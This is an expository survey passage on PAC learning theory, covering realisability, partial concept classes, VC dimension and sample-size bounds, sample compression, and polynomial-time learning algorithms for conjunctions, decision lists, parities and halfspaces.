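Data can refute it. If two animals have the same attributes and different labels, realisability is false for every class. Labels that do not contradict each other can still rule out a particular class. For example, if 10 and 01 both have label 1 and 11 has label 0, no conjunction fits, because the only conjunction that accepts both 10 and 01 is "always 1". (For some classes, finding out whether any rule fits a sample is itself a hard computation.)

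No sample can confirm the assumption. Suppose the best conjunction mislabels one animal in a thousand. It will fit a random sample of 500 animals with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. With 3,000 animals the probability falls to 0.05, but much rarer exceptions would still go unnoticed. Even a sample containing all 4,096 strings does not prove the assumption, because the source might label one of them differently next time.

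How much evidence a good fit provides depends on the class. If the class contains every function, some function in it will fit any sample that has no contradictions, so a fit is no evidence. But if coin tosses decided the labels of 100 different animals, the chance that any of the 531,441 conjunctions would fit them all would be at most 531,441/2¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁵.

A good fit can also be a reason to trust the hypothesis without any assumption about the target. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David bound the probability that a bad rule fits every example. A conjunction with error above 1% fits 2,000 random animals with probability at most 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, about two in a billion. Multiplying this by the number of conjunctions shows that the chance of *any* such conjunction fitting is below one in a thousand. They present the argument under realisability, but this step holds wherever the labels come from,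 provided the examples are independent draws from one distribution.

Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*, prove guarantees of this kind for many infinite classes. They also let the user try a list of classes, each richer than the last, and keep whichever gives the best guarantee among those that fit. To keep the total failure probability within δ, they divide it among the classes as δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, which adds up to δ. Someone who already has data can therefore check whether a rule in the class fits them instead of assuming realisability. The assumption is more useful before the data arrive, since it guarantees that some rule in the class will fit.

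### Partial concepts

Sometimes a designer knows how the rule and the inputs relate, and halfspaces over many numerical attributes are the classic example. The *VC dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) notes that halfspaces with d attributes and a boundary through the origin have VC dimension d, so learning them takes many examples when d is large. But the designer may know that no inputs lie close to the boundary. If all inputs lie in a ball of radius R and at least a distance γ (the *margin*) from the boundary, the number of examples depends on R²/γ² instead of d. For R = 1 and γ = 0.1, this ratio is 100, even with a million attributes. The perceptron, a learning algorithm that Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958, benefits from a margin in this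 way.

An ordinary concept labels every input, including those near the boundary, so it cannot express the assumption that there are no borderline cases. Alon and colleagues therefore use *partial concepts*, functions that take the values 0, 1 and ⋆, where ⋆ means "undefined". A halfspace with margin γ has the value ⋆ on every input closer than γ to its boundary. A source of examples is realisable by a partial class if, with probability 1, every sample it produces fits some partial concept in the class that is defined on all the sample's inputs, so realisability restricts the inputs as well as the labels.

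Partial concepts are also useful for problems that don't involve margins. *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (Cheung, Hatami and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learner that predicts from a person's voting record which political positions the person will approve of. Prediction may be impossible on questions where the person has no firm opinion, so the concept can take the value ⋆ there, which makes either answer acceptable. Alon and colleagues mention photographs of animals, which probably occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible images. A partial concept for "cat" can be undefined outside that part.

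Alon and colleagues proved that a partial class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, as for ordinary classes. But the standard method for ordinary classes, outputting any rule in the class that fits enough examples, no longer works. Suppose a class contains every partial concept that assigns 0 to 500 of 1,000 inputs and is undefined (⋆) on the rest. The label 1 never occurs, so the rule "always 0" is perfect without any data. That rule is not in the class, however, and a learner that has to output a member of the class must guess which 500 inputs the target covers. After 250 examples, at least half of the 500 are still unseen. If the target was chosen at random, the learner's concept will be undefined on at least a third of the 500 on average, and each ⋆ counts as a mistake.

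Filling in the blanks solves this particular problem, since replacing every ⋆ by 0 leaves an ordinary class with one member. An ordinary class that fills in the blanks of every partial concept is called a *disambiguation*. Partial concepts are more than a convenient notation, because some learnable partial classes have no learnable disambiguation. Alon and colleagues constructed a partial class with VC dimension 1 whose disambiguations all have infinite VC dimension and are therefore not learnable. For this class, a learner cannot safely choose an ordinary class and output any rule in it that fits the training data. Alon and colleagues' general algorithm instead computes the label of each new input from the whole training set, as nearest neighbours does.

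Some margin assumptions do fit into an ordinary class. Suppose the designer knows only that inputs with different labels are at least γ apart, an exact version of the assumption behind nearest neighbours. In a fixed number of dimensions, we can divide the ball of possible inputs into cells less than γ across. No cell can contain inputs with different labels, so the ordinary class of all functions that give each cell a single label is a disambiguation. Alon and colleagues showed that the VC dimension of this class is comparable to that of the partial class, although both grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

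For halfspaces with a margin, they left the question open and guessed that the answer was no. Bourneuf, Kiladjian and Thomassé (2026) proved this guess correct in *Ramsey Obstructions to Disambiguation*. In their version, the inputs are points on a high-dimensional sphere, and each concept has a pole. Points within an angle ε of the pole have label 0, points within ε of the opposite pole have label 1, and all other points are undefined. For any fixed ε below 90 degrees, the VC dimension of this partial class has a bound that does not depend on the sphere's dimension. But the VC dimension of its disambiguations must grow without limit as the sphere's dimension increases, even if ε is one degree and each concept is undefined on nearly the whole sphere. The proof treats filling in the blanks as colouring with two colours and uses Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that every large enough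 colouring must contain.

Very easy partial classes can have the same property. Cheung and colleagues found one for which every disambiguation has infinite VC dimension. Yet a learner that predicts labels one at a time, and is given the correct label after each prediction, can always learn it with at most two mistakes. Bourneuf and colleagues reduced the number of mistakes to one.

The difficulty is in extending every partial concept exactly. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026) shows that, on any finite set of inputs, a limited number of ordinary functions can approximate all the partial concepts, so that each concept disagrees with at least one of the functions on only a small fraction of the set. The number depends only on that fraction and the VC dimension, but different sets of inputs may need different functions. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic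 PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, used approximations of this kind to show that, when realisability fails, partial classes need no more examples than ordinary classes of the same VC dimension, up to a constant factor. Earlier work had shown the same for the realisable case.

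## How many examples a class needs

Under realisability, a learner can simply output any rule in its hypothesis class H that agrees with every example. Such a rule is called a *consistent hypothesis*. This method fails only if a rule with error above ε happens to fit the whole sample. When H is finite, a short calculation gives a number of examples that makes this unlikely.

### Counting the rules

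The calculation generalises the one for conjunctions in the previous section.

1. The learner draws m examples and outputs a rule in H that agrees with all of them. Realisability guarantees that there is one.
2. Take any fixed bad rule. It agrees with a single random example with probability below 1 − ε.
3. The examples are independent, so this rule agrees with all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm).
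4. H contains at most |H| bad rules. The chance that at least one of them fits the sample is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |H| × exp(−εm).
5. This is at most δ if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Only step 1 uses realisability. In step 4 we have to count every bad rule because the learner chooses its rule after seeing the sample. Goldberg and colleagues point out that H may differ from the class that contains the target, as long as the learner can always find a consistent rule in H.

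The table applies the bound to rules on 20 input bits, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Class | Number of rules | Natural logarithm | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | 2²⁰ | 13.9 | 169 |
| Conjunctions | 3²⁰ | 22.0 | 250 |
| Circuits of 100 two-input gates | at most 226,576¹⁰⁰ | 1,233 | about 12,400 |
| All functions | 2 to the power 1,048,576 | 726,817 | about 7.3 million |

Each gate can compute any of the 16 functions of two bits, and each of its two inputs can come from any of the 20 input bits or the other 99 gates. That gives 16 × 119² = 226,576 choices per gate. Multiplying these choices across all the gates overcounts the functions, because some combinations contain loops and many different circuits compute the same function.

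For the class of all functions, the bound is larger than the number of possible inputs, 1,048,576. A learner with that many examples would do about as well by memorising them, and the no-free-lunch argument shows that every method needs a sample of roughly that order.

The bound depends on the logarithm of |H|, so squaring the number of rules at most doubles the number of examples. For conjunctions, reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the number needed only from 250 to 358, while halving ε doubles it.

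### Occam's razor

The logarithm of |H| also measures how long the rules' descriptions are. If ℓ bits are enough to describe any rule in H, then ln|H| is at most 0.693ℓ, and the learner needs at most (0.693ℓ + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. At ε = 0.1, each extra bit of description adds about seven examples to this bound. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth published this result in 1987 in *Occam's Razor*, named after the maxim that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

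A circuit of 100 gates takes about 1,780 bits to write down, or about 18 per gate. A learner that fits such a circuit to 12,400 labels has compressed them to a seventh of their length. There are too few circuits of this length for an inaccurate one to fit so many labels by luck.

The description of a learner's rule can grow with the sample, as long as it grows more slowly. Suppose a learner given m examples outputs a rule that takes 1,000√m bits to describe. At ε = 0.1, about 48 million examples are enough, because beyond that point the sample is larger than a description of that length requires. Ten Cate (2026), in *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas*, calls an efficient learner of this kind an *Occam algorithm* if the length of its output grows at most like m raised to a power less than 1.

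The theorem gives a reason to trust short descriptions, but it doesn't imply that the world is simple. Any list of 2ˡ rules, however contrived, would give the same guarantee as l-bit descriptions, provided someone wrote the list before seeing the data. The bound for parities, for example, is lower than the bound for conjunctions because there are fewer parities on the same variables.

### The VC dimension

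A bound based on the number of rules in a class doesn't work when the class is infinite, as it is for rectangles whose sides can lie anywhere. Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Machine Learning*, suggest storing each number in 64 bits, which makes the class finite. A rectangle then takes 4 × 64 = 256 bits, and the bound gives 1,804 examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With 32-bit numbers, it gives 918. But using half as many bits doesn't make it twice as easy to predict which papayas are tasty, so the number of rules must be the wrong measure of how hard a class is to learn.

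A better measure is the number of ways the class can label the inputs in the sample. Consider intervals on a line, where a rule outputs 1 between two limits and 0 elsewhere. There are infinitely many intervals, but on 100 distinct points, an interval can give the label 1 only to a run of consecutive points, or to none. Intervals can therefore produce only 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, and two intervals that label the sample identically fit it equally well.

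The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, or *shatter*. For intervals it is 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither. With three points, no interval can contain the outer two without the middle one.

Halfspaces in the plane have VC dimension 3. A straight line can separate any subset of a triangle's corners from the rest, but no set of four points allows this. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, no line separates it from those three. Otherwise the points form a four-sided figure, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. In general, halfspaces with d attributes have VC dimension d + 1, or d if the boundary must pass through the origin.

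In these examples the VC dimension is close to the number of adjustable numbers in the rule, but not always in others. The rule "output 1 if sin(ax) ≥ 0" has only one adjustable number, a, but its VC dimension is infinite, because a fast enough wave can produce any pattern of labels on suitably chosen points.

For a finite class, the VC dimension is at most log₂|H|, since shattering d points takes 2ᵈ different rules. It can be much smaller. Goldberg and colleagues note that there are at most 2 to the power O(n²) halfspaces on n bits, so counting them gives a bound that grows like n². Their VC dimension is only n + 1. (The notation O(n²) means "at most some constant times n²".)

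The Sauer–Shelah–Perles lemma explains why the VC dimension is enough to estimate how many examples a class needs. A class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in at most (m + 1)ᵈ ways. When m is at most d, the class may produce every possible labelling. Beyond that, the number of labellings it can produce grows only polynomially in m, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each additional input.

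To turn this into a bound on the sample size, imagine a second sample of m examples that the learner never sees. A bad rule that fits the first sample will probably make at least εm/2 mistakes on the second. Now mix the 2m examples and divide them at random into two halves. For a given pattern of labels, the chance that all its mistakes land in the second half is at most 2 to the power −εm/2. There are at most (2m + 1)ᵈ patterns to consider, so the chance that any bad rule fits the first sample is, up to a factor of 2, at most

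(2m + 1)ᵈ × 2^(−εm/2).

The first factor grows polynomially with m and the second shrinks exponentially, so the product eventually becomes as small as we like. Solving for m gives an upper bound, which Vapnik proved in 1982 and Blumer and colleagues in 1989. Any learner that outputs a consistent rule from a class of VC dimension d needs at most a constant times

(d × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples.

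Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, also gives a known lower bound with explicit constants. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every learner needs at least (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. To see why, take d inputs that the class shatters. Give one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and divide the remaining 8ε equally among the others. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples contains an average of (d − 1)/4 draws of these rare inputs, so on average it misses at least three quarters of them. If the labels are chosen by coin toss, as in the no-free-lunch proof, the learner can only guess on the missing inputs, so its expected error is at least 3ε.

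Another lower bound, (1 − ε)/ε × ln(1/δ), comes from two rules that differ only on a rare input, which the sample may never include. Together, these bounds show that the number of examples must grow at least as fast as (d + log(1/δ))/ε. If we ignore computing time, a class is therefore PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

### Removing the last logarithm

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log(1/ε) in the term containing d. For more than thirty years, nobody knew which bound was tight for the best possible learner.

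For learners that must output a rule from the class, the logarithmic factor in the upper bound is sometimes necessary. Suppose there are 101 inputs, and each rule in the class labels exactly one of them "yes". The VC dimension is 1, because no rule labels two inputs "yes". Suppose also that the input the target labels "yes" never occurs, and the other 100 are equally likely. Every label in the sample is then "no", and the learner must guess which unseen input the target labels "yes". A wrong guess has error 1%. After 201 examples, about 13 of the 100 possible inputs are still unseen, so a random guess is wrong about 93% of the time. Seeing all 100 takes 519 draws on average, and for N inputs this number grows like N ln N, which is where the logarithm comes from.

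We can get around the problem by splitting the same 201 examples into three blocks of 67, choosing a consistent rule for each block at random, and outputting the majority answer. Each rule has a wrong exception more often than before, because it is chosen using fewer examples. But the vote is wrong only where two of the rules share the same wrong exception, which happens about 3% of the time. The vote usually produces "always no", which is not in the class and makes no errors on this distribution.

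Hans Simon had used the same idea for general classes. Suppose a first rule has error 2%. A second, independent sample of 10,000 examples will contain about 200 on which the first rule is wrong. A rule that fits the second sample gets all 200 right, so it is probably right on most of the region where the first rule fails. Two such rules rarely make the same mistake. Simon's analysis reduced the logarithm to an extremely slowly growing function, and Hanneke then removed it completely by training the voters on carefully chosen, overlapping parts of the data. The optimal number of examples is therefore

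(d + log(1/δ)) / ε,

up to a constant factor.

Hanneke's algorithm uses about m^0.79 voters for a sample of m examples, or about 1,500 for a sample of 10,000. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed that bagging, an older method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, is also optimal. Bagging trains each voter on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the sample. By Larsen's formula, 233 voters are enough for 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

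A majority vote of three voters is enough to make the best possible use of the data, up to a constant factor. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, split the sample into three blocks, as in the example above, and proved that the vote's average error is optimal. They conjectured that the vote is also optimal in the stricter PAC sense, where the error must be small with probability 1 − δ, and *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) proves the conjecture.

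### Monotone functions and the size of the target

A class can be hard to learn even when all its rules obey a clear regularity. Monotone functions are an example. A function is *monotone* if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Suppose an exam has 20 questions and an unknown marking rule decides who passes. The rule is monotone if answering one more question correctly never turns a pass into a fail, as we might expect of any sensible exam.

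There are 184,756 ways to answer exactly ten of the 20 questions correctly. None of these sets of correct answers contains another, so a monotone rule can pass any selection of them and fail the others. The class therefore shatters all 184,756. No larger set can be shattered, because a shattered set cannot contain two answer sheets where one has all the other's correct answers and more.

By the lower bound, any learner needs at least 57,736 examples to reach ε = 0.1 with δ = 0.01. For an exam with 100 questions, it needs at least about 3 × 10²⁸ examples. Halfspaces on 100 bits, by contrast, have VC dimension 101. Monotonicity lets the learner deduce many labels from a few examples when some inputs lie above others. But the guarantee must hold for every distribution, including one in which every candidate gets exactly half of the questions right, so that no input lies above another.

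Restricting the types of gate in a formula has a similar limitation. Ten Cate considers formulas of any size built from a fixed set of gate types. If the only gates are ANDs, or only ORs, or only exclusive-ors (with the constants 0 and 1 allowed in each case), the VC dimension for n variables is at most n + 1. For every set of gate types outside these three families, the VC dimension grows exponentially with n.

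The growth is exponential even if every gate is the majority of three bits. For n = 20, there are 512 strings that start with 1, continue with any nine bits and then the same nine bits flipped, and end with 0. The majority of 0, x and y is x AND y, and the majority of 1, x and y is x OR y. Since the last bit of these strings is always 0 and the first is always 1, majority gates can build any formula of ANDs and ORs on them. Each string has ten ones, so any labelling of the 512 strings matches some monotone function, which a formula of ANDs and ORs can express.

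Ten Cate concludes that no algorithm can learn all formulas built from such gates using a sample polynomial in n alone. This follows from the VC dimension and needs no unproved assumption about computation. The difficulty disappears if the learner knows a limit on the target's size and may use more examples when the limit is higher. Circuits of 100 AND and OR gates compute only monotone functions, and on 100 input bits there are at most (2 × 199²)¹⁰⁰ such circuits. By the counting bound, about 11,300 examples are enough for this class, compared with 3 × 10²⁸ for all monotone functions. Most monotone functions need enormous circuits, and excluding them reduces the number of examples needed far more than monotonicity does.

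### Describing a rule by examples

For an infinite class, no fixed number of bits can describe every rule, but a few of the examples may be enough to recover the labels of all of them. Suppose a newcomer has tasted 1,000 papayas, and the tasty ones are those whose colour and softness fall inside a certain rectangle. The newcomer can keep just four tasty papayas, those with the lowest and highest values of colour and softness. The smallest rectangle around these four contains all the tasty papayas. It also lies inside the true rectangle, so it contains no papayas that aren't tasty, and the four are enough to recover all 1,000 labels.

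Nick Littlestone and Warmuth called this *sample compression* in 1986. A scheme of size k has a compressor, which picks at most k examples from any sample that fits the class, and a reconstructor, which turns them into a rule that is correct on the whole sample. The compressor may also add a few bits of side information.

Compression guarantees learning for much the same reason that a short description does. Once we fix which k positions in the sample to keep, the reconstructed rule depends only on the examples at those positions, so the other m − k examples are a fresh test of it. A rule with error above ε passes this test with probability at most exp(−ε(m − k)). Multiplying by the number of possible selections bounds the probability that any selection produces a rule that has error above ε but still passes. For rectangles, 218 examples are therefore enough at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, compared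 with 1,804 from the count with 64-bit numbers.

Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether the reverse is true, that is, whether every class of finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that size O(d) is always enough. In 2016 Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved the first bound that did not depend on the sample size, with a scheme of size 2 to the power O(d). Cai, Gupta and colleagues reduced this to O(d² log² d) examples, with O(d log² d) bits of side information, in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (November 2026).

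In their scheme, the compressor and the reconstructor share a fixed ordering of all the rules in the class. (By an earlier result, it is enough to consider finite classes.) The compressor selects a set W of inputs from the sample. Two rules belong to the same group if they agree on all of W, and the first rule in each group represents it. By the lemma of Sauer, Shelah and Perles, there are at most (|W| + 1)ᵈ groups, so a small set of inputs, even without labels, specifies a manageable list of representatives.

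The compressor then has to encode the weight of each representative's vote. It begins with equal weights, finds the example on which the vote does worst, reduces the weight of the representatives that got it wrong, and repeats. After O(d log d) rounds, the average of all these votes is correct on the whole sample. The compressor keeps the examples it used, so the reconstructor can repeat the same steps and obtain the same weights.

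This works only if some weighting of the representatives is right by a clear margin on every example, so most of the proof is about choosing W. At first W is empty and all the weight is on a rule that fits the sample. In each round, the compressor moves weight towards rules that come earlier in the ordering, while allowing only a tiny increase in error on each example. If the compressor can get a quarter of the weight onto the representatives, it stops. Otherwise it adds O(d log d) inputs to W, which split the groups and spread the weight more evenly among them. Each time, the *entropy* of the weights, a measure of this spread, rises by more than 1/128 of a bit. The entropy cannot exceed d × log₂(|W| + 1), so the process ends within O(d log d) rounds.

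Cogentic, an AI system that coordinates several agents and ran on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, found the proof without any hints about how to approach the conjecture. Its first scheme had size about d¹⁶, and it improved this in several steps to the final bound, at a total cost of about $344. Cai and colleagues then simplified the proof.

Their paper left open the conjecture that O(d) examples are enough. Some classes need at least d examples, and nobody knows of a class that needs more than d labelled examples. The new scheme reconstructs a rule as a weighted vote, which may lie outside the class. Chernikov (2026) proved in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that a scheme can always return a member of the class, but with the older, exponential size. For the partial concepts of the previous section, even the weaker conjecture fails, since some learnable partial classes of VC dimension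 1 have no compression scheme of bounded size.

Sample compression does not reduce the number of examples needed, because a scheme of size d² log² d gives a worse bound than the optimal d/ε. The new theorem is interesting because it implies that whenever a class is learnable, a sample of any size contains a small part, roughly d² examples, from which all the other labels follow. The proof does not bound the time needed to find that part.

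### When the number may depend on the target

Each of these bounds gives a single sample size that works for every target and distribution. Suppose instead that the constants in the error rate may depend on the target and distribution. *A Theory of Universal Learning* proves that the best guaranteed rate at which the error falls is then exponential, proportional to 1/m, or arbitrarily slow, depending on the class.

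Thresholds, which output 1 for every number from some point t upwards, can have either of the first two rates. If the inputs are whole numbers, there is a closest possible input on each side of the boundary. Once the sample contains both, the learner makes no more mistakes, and the chance of missing either one shrinks exponentially as m grows. If the inputs can be any real numbers, there may be no closest input, and the error falls only like 1/m.

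A class can have infinite VC dimension and still allow an exponential rate. Suppose the inputs are divided into separate blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more points, and the class contains every rule that labels points "yes" only within a single block. The class shatters each block, so it is not PAC learnable. But a learner can answer "no" everywhere until it sees its first "yes", which identifies the block and leaves only finitely many rules to choose from. The number of examples it needs depends on the size of that block, which is not known beforehand.

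An exponential rate may also be of little practical use. The class of all functions on 20 bits is finite, so it has an exponential rate. If the inputs are uniform and the learner memorises the labels it sees and guesses the rest, its expected error after m examples is ½ × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)ᵐ, which halves about every 727,000 examples.

### Circuits of polynomial size

The counting bound also covers the richest class in the theory. For circuits with s two-input gates on n input bits, each gate has fewer than 16(n + s)² possibilities, so

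(s × ln(16(n + s)²) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough. If s is at most some fixed power of n, this is a polynomial in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ). With n = 100 and s = 10,000, for example, it comes to about 2.1 million examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, although there are more than 10³⁰ possible inputs.

The same bound applies to smaller classes of functions that such circuits can compute, including the pseudo-random functions of cryptography. The learner can output any circuit of the right size that fits the examples, but the bound doesn't limit how long it takes to find one.

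## Classes that can be learned quickly, and why

A learner could find a consistent rule by trying every rule in the class, but this usually takes far too long. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 1,129 examples are enough to learn a conjunction on 100 bits, but there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions to try. Every fast algorithm avoids this search by using some structural feature of its class.

### Conjunctions: crossing out literals

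Valiant's elimination algorithm of 1984 starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals. This conjunction contains both x₁ and ¬x₁, so it outputs 0 on every input. For each positive example, the algorithm removes the literals that are false on that example, because a conjunction containing any of them would label the example 0.

| Example | Label | Literals removed | Hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
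| (start) | | | all eight literals |
| 1100 | 1 | ¬x₁, ¬x₂, x₃, x₄ | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄ |
| 0110 | 0 | none | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄ |
| 1101 | 1 | ¬x₄ | x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ |
| 1000 | 1 | x₂ | x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ |

The algorithm ignores negative examples, yet its hypothesis always fits them. The target's literals are true on every positive example, so the algorithm never removes them. The hypothesis therefore contains every literal in the target, perhaps with extra ones, and outputs 0 wherever the target does. It can wrongly reject an input, as it would have rejected the input 1000 before the last example, but it can never wrongly accept one.

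With 100 bits and 1,129 examples, the algorithm makes at most 226,000 checks of a literal against an example. The algorithm works because one of the conjunctions that fit the positive examples is always the strictest, meaning that it outputs 1 only where all the others do. To learn disjunctions, the algorithm instead uses the negative examples, removing the literals that are true on them.

### Short clauses as new variables

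Elimination can also learn k-CNF formulas if the program first computes a new variable for each clause of at most k literals. On four bits with k = 2, there are 32 such clauses: 8 single literals and 24 ORs of two literals on different variables. On the input 1100, for example, the variable for x₁ ∨ x₄ is 1 and the variable for x₃ ∨ x₄ is 0. A 2-CNF formula is a conjunction of some of these 32 variables, so the learner can start with all of them and remove any that is 0 on a positive example.

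The new variables depend heavily on one another, even if the original bits were independent coin tosses, because x₁ = 1 makes every clause containing x₁ true. Elimination works under every distribution, so it can handle this dependence. Servedio calls the use of such new variables feature expansion, and most of the algorithms below use it.

There are at most (2n)ᵏ clauses of at most k literals, so the running time is n^O(k). With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 million clauses for k = 3 and about 2 × 10¹⁶ for k = 10.

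Any algorithm for learning k-CNF needs about that many examples. Each input with exactly k zeros makes exactly one OR of k unnegated variables false, so a formula can give it the label 0 by including that clause, or 1 by leaving it out, without affecting the other inputs of this kind. The class therefore shatters the set of all such inputs, which has 161,700 members for n = 100 and k = 3.

The same algorithm learns k-term DNF formulas, since multiplying out the brackets turns them into k-CNFs. The obstacle is running time, not the number of examples. There are at most 3¹⁰⁰⁰ formulas with ten terms on 100 variables, so about 11,000 examples would be enough at ε = 0.1. But Servedio reports that, for constant k, the best known running time is still n^O(k), four decades after Valiant's paper.

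### Decision lists and decision trees

Rivest's algorithm for 1-decision lists is greedy, so it takes any rule that works now and never changes it later. It looks for a literal such that all the examples that satisfy it have the same label, and makes that literal and label the first rule of the list. It then sets those examples aside and repeats the search on the rest.

Suppose the sample on three bits is 110 with label 1, 011 with label 0, 001 with label 1 and 000 with label 0. The decision list begins "if x₁ then 1", because x₁ is the only literal for which all the examples that satisfy it have the same label. The literal x₂, for example, is satisfied by both 110 and 011, whose labels differ. With 110 removed, only 011 satisfies x₂, so the next rule is "else if x₂ then 0". The last two examples give "else if x₃ then 1, else 0".

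If the target is a decision list, the algorithm can always add a test or finish its list. It can add the earliest test in the target list that some remaining example satisfies. No remaining example satisfies any test before it, so the target gives the same label to all remaining examples that satisfy it. If the remaining examples satisfy none of the target's tests, they all have the default label and the list is finished. The algorithm may pick a different test, but the same argument applies to the examples that are left. With conjunctions of up to k literals as new variables, the algorithm learns k-decision lists in time n^O(k).

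Rivest's algorithm also learns decision trees. A tree with s leaves has at least one leaf at depth log₂ s or less, since a tree whose leaves were all deeper would have more than s of them. We use the path to this leaf as the first test of a decision list, with the leaf's label as output. For inputs that fail the test, we can delete the leaf and replace its parent with the other branch, which leaves a tree with s − 1 leaves. Repeating this turns the tree into a decision list whose tests have at most log₂ s literals, so the algorithm learns it in time n^O(log s). In 1992, Avrim Blum noticed that decision lists give this bound. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler had already reached it in 1989 with a recursive algorithm that builds the tree directly.

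This running time grows faster than any polynomial if s grows with n. For trees with 1,000 leaves on 100 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ possible tests of up to nine literals, although about 67,000 examples would be enough to choose among the trees. Shorter tests are not always enough, because a complete tree with s leaves can compute the parity of log₂ s variables. Fixing only some of those variables leaves the parity undecided, so no test with fewer than log₂ s literals could be the first rule. A faster algorithm would have to use something other than decision lists.

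### Parities: solving equations

For parities, each example is a linear equation. Let aᵢ be 1 if the variable xᵢ belongs to the target's hidden set and 0 if it does not, and do all arithmetic modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Four examples on four bits might give these equations:

- 1100 with label 1: a₁ + a₂ = 1
- 0110 with label 1: a₂ + a₃ = 1
- 0011 with label 0: a₃ + a₄ = 0
- 1110 with label 0: a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0

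Adding the equation for 1100 to the one for 1110 cancels a₁ and a₂ and leaves a₃ = 1. Then a₄ = 1, a₂ = 0 and a₁ = 1, so the target is x₁ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄. Gaussian elimination solves such systems in polynomial time for any number of variables. If the examples leave some aᵢ undetermined, the learner can pick any solution, since every solution fits the sample.

The learner can work out the labels of some strings it hasn't seen, because the label of a sum of inputs is the sum of their labels. For example, if 1100 and 0110 are both labelled 1, their bitwise sum modulo 2, 1010, must be labelled 1 + 1 = 0.

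If feature expansion adds products of up to k bits as new variables, the same method also learns every polynomial of degree k in modulo-2 arithmetic in time n^O(k). An AND of several parity conditions is also learnable in polynomial time. The bitwise sum of any three inputs that satisfy such an AND also satisfies it, so the learner can output the smallest set that contains the positive examples and is closed under these sums. For ordinary conjunctions, which are ANDs of conditions on single variables, Valiant's algorithm likewise outputs the smallest set that contains the positive examples and can be defined by a conjunction.

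### Halfspaces: solving inequalities

An example of a halfspace gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights and threshold. Suppose that on three bits the inputs 110 and 011 have label 1, while 101 and 010 have label 0. With weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and threshold θ, the learner needs

w₁ + w₂ ≥ θ, w₂ + w₃ ≥ θ, w₁ + w₃ ≤ θ − 1, w₂ ≤ θ − 1.

(Multiplying the weights and θ by a positive constant does not change the rule, so "less than θ" can become "at most θ − 1".) One solution is w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2, w₃ = 1 and θ = 3.

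Finding weights that satisfy a list of linear inequalities is a case of linear programming, for which Leonid Khachiyan gave a polynomial-time algorithm in 1979. The solutions form a convex set, meaning that if two choices of weights fit the sample, so does any average of them. They therefore make up a single region without holes, which an algorithm can approach step by step. Halfspaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, so learning them also takes few examples.

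Khachiyan's algorithm is only weakly polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of bits needed to write the data down. Servedio's survey describes it as a famous open question whether there is a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose operation count does not depend on those bits. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released such an algorithm on November 24, 2026. The new algorithm makes little difference to learning from yes/no attributes, where every coefficient is 0 or 1. For numerical attributes such as a papaya's colour, the number of operations no longer has to depend on how precisely they were measured.

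### Signs of polynomials

Halfspaces cannot express x₁ ⊕ x₂, but they can if the learner adds the product x₁x₂ as a third attribute. The rule is then

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − ½ ≥ 0,

whose left side is ½ on 10 and 01 and −½ on 00 and 11. A rule of this form, which outputs 1 where some polynomial of degree d is at least 0, is a *polynomial threshold function* of degree d. The *sign degree* of a function is the smallest d for which it has such a form.

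Learning polynomial threshold functions is the same as learning halfspaces over more attributes. Hellerstein and Servedio (2007), in *On PAC learning algorithms for rich Boolean function classes*, work through the case d = 2. The program computes a new attribute for the product of each pair of variables, runs linear programming on the enlarged examples, and then puts the products back into the answer. For 100 variables there are 5,050 attributes in all. Squares are unnecessary, because x² = x when x is 0 or 1. For general d there are at most about nᵈ products, which gives the most widely useful theorem in this part of the field:

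*If every function in a class has sign degree at most d, linear programming learns the class in time n^O(d).*

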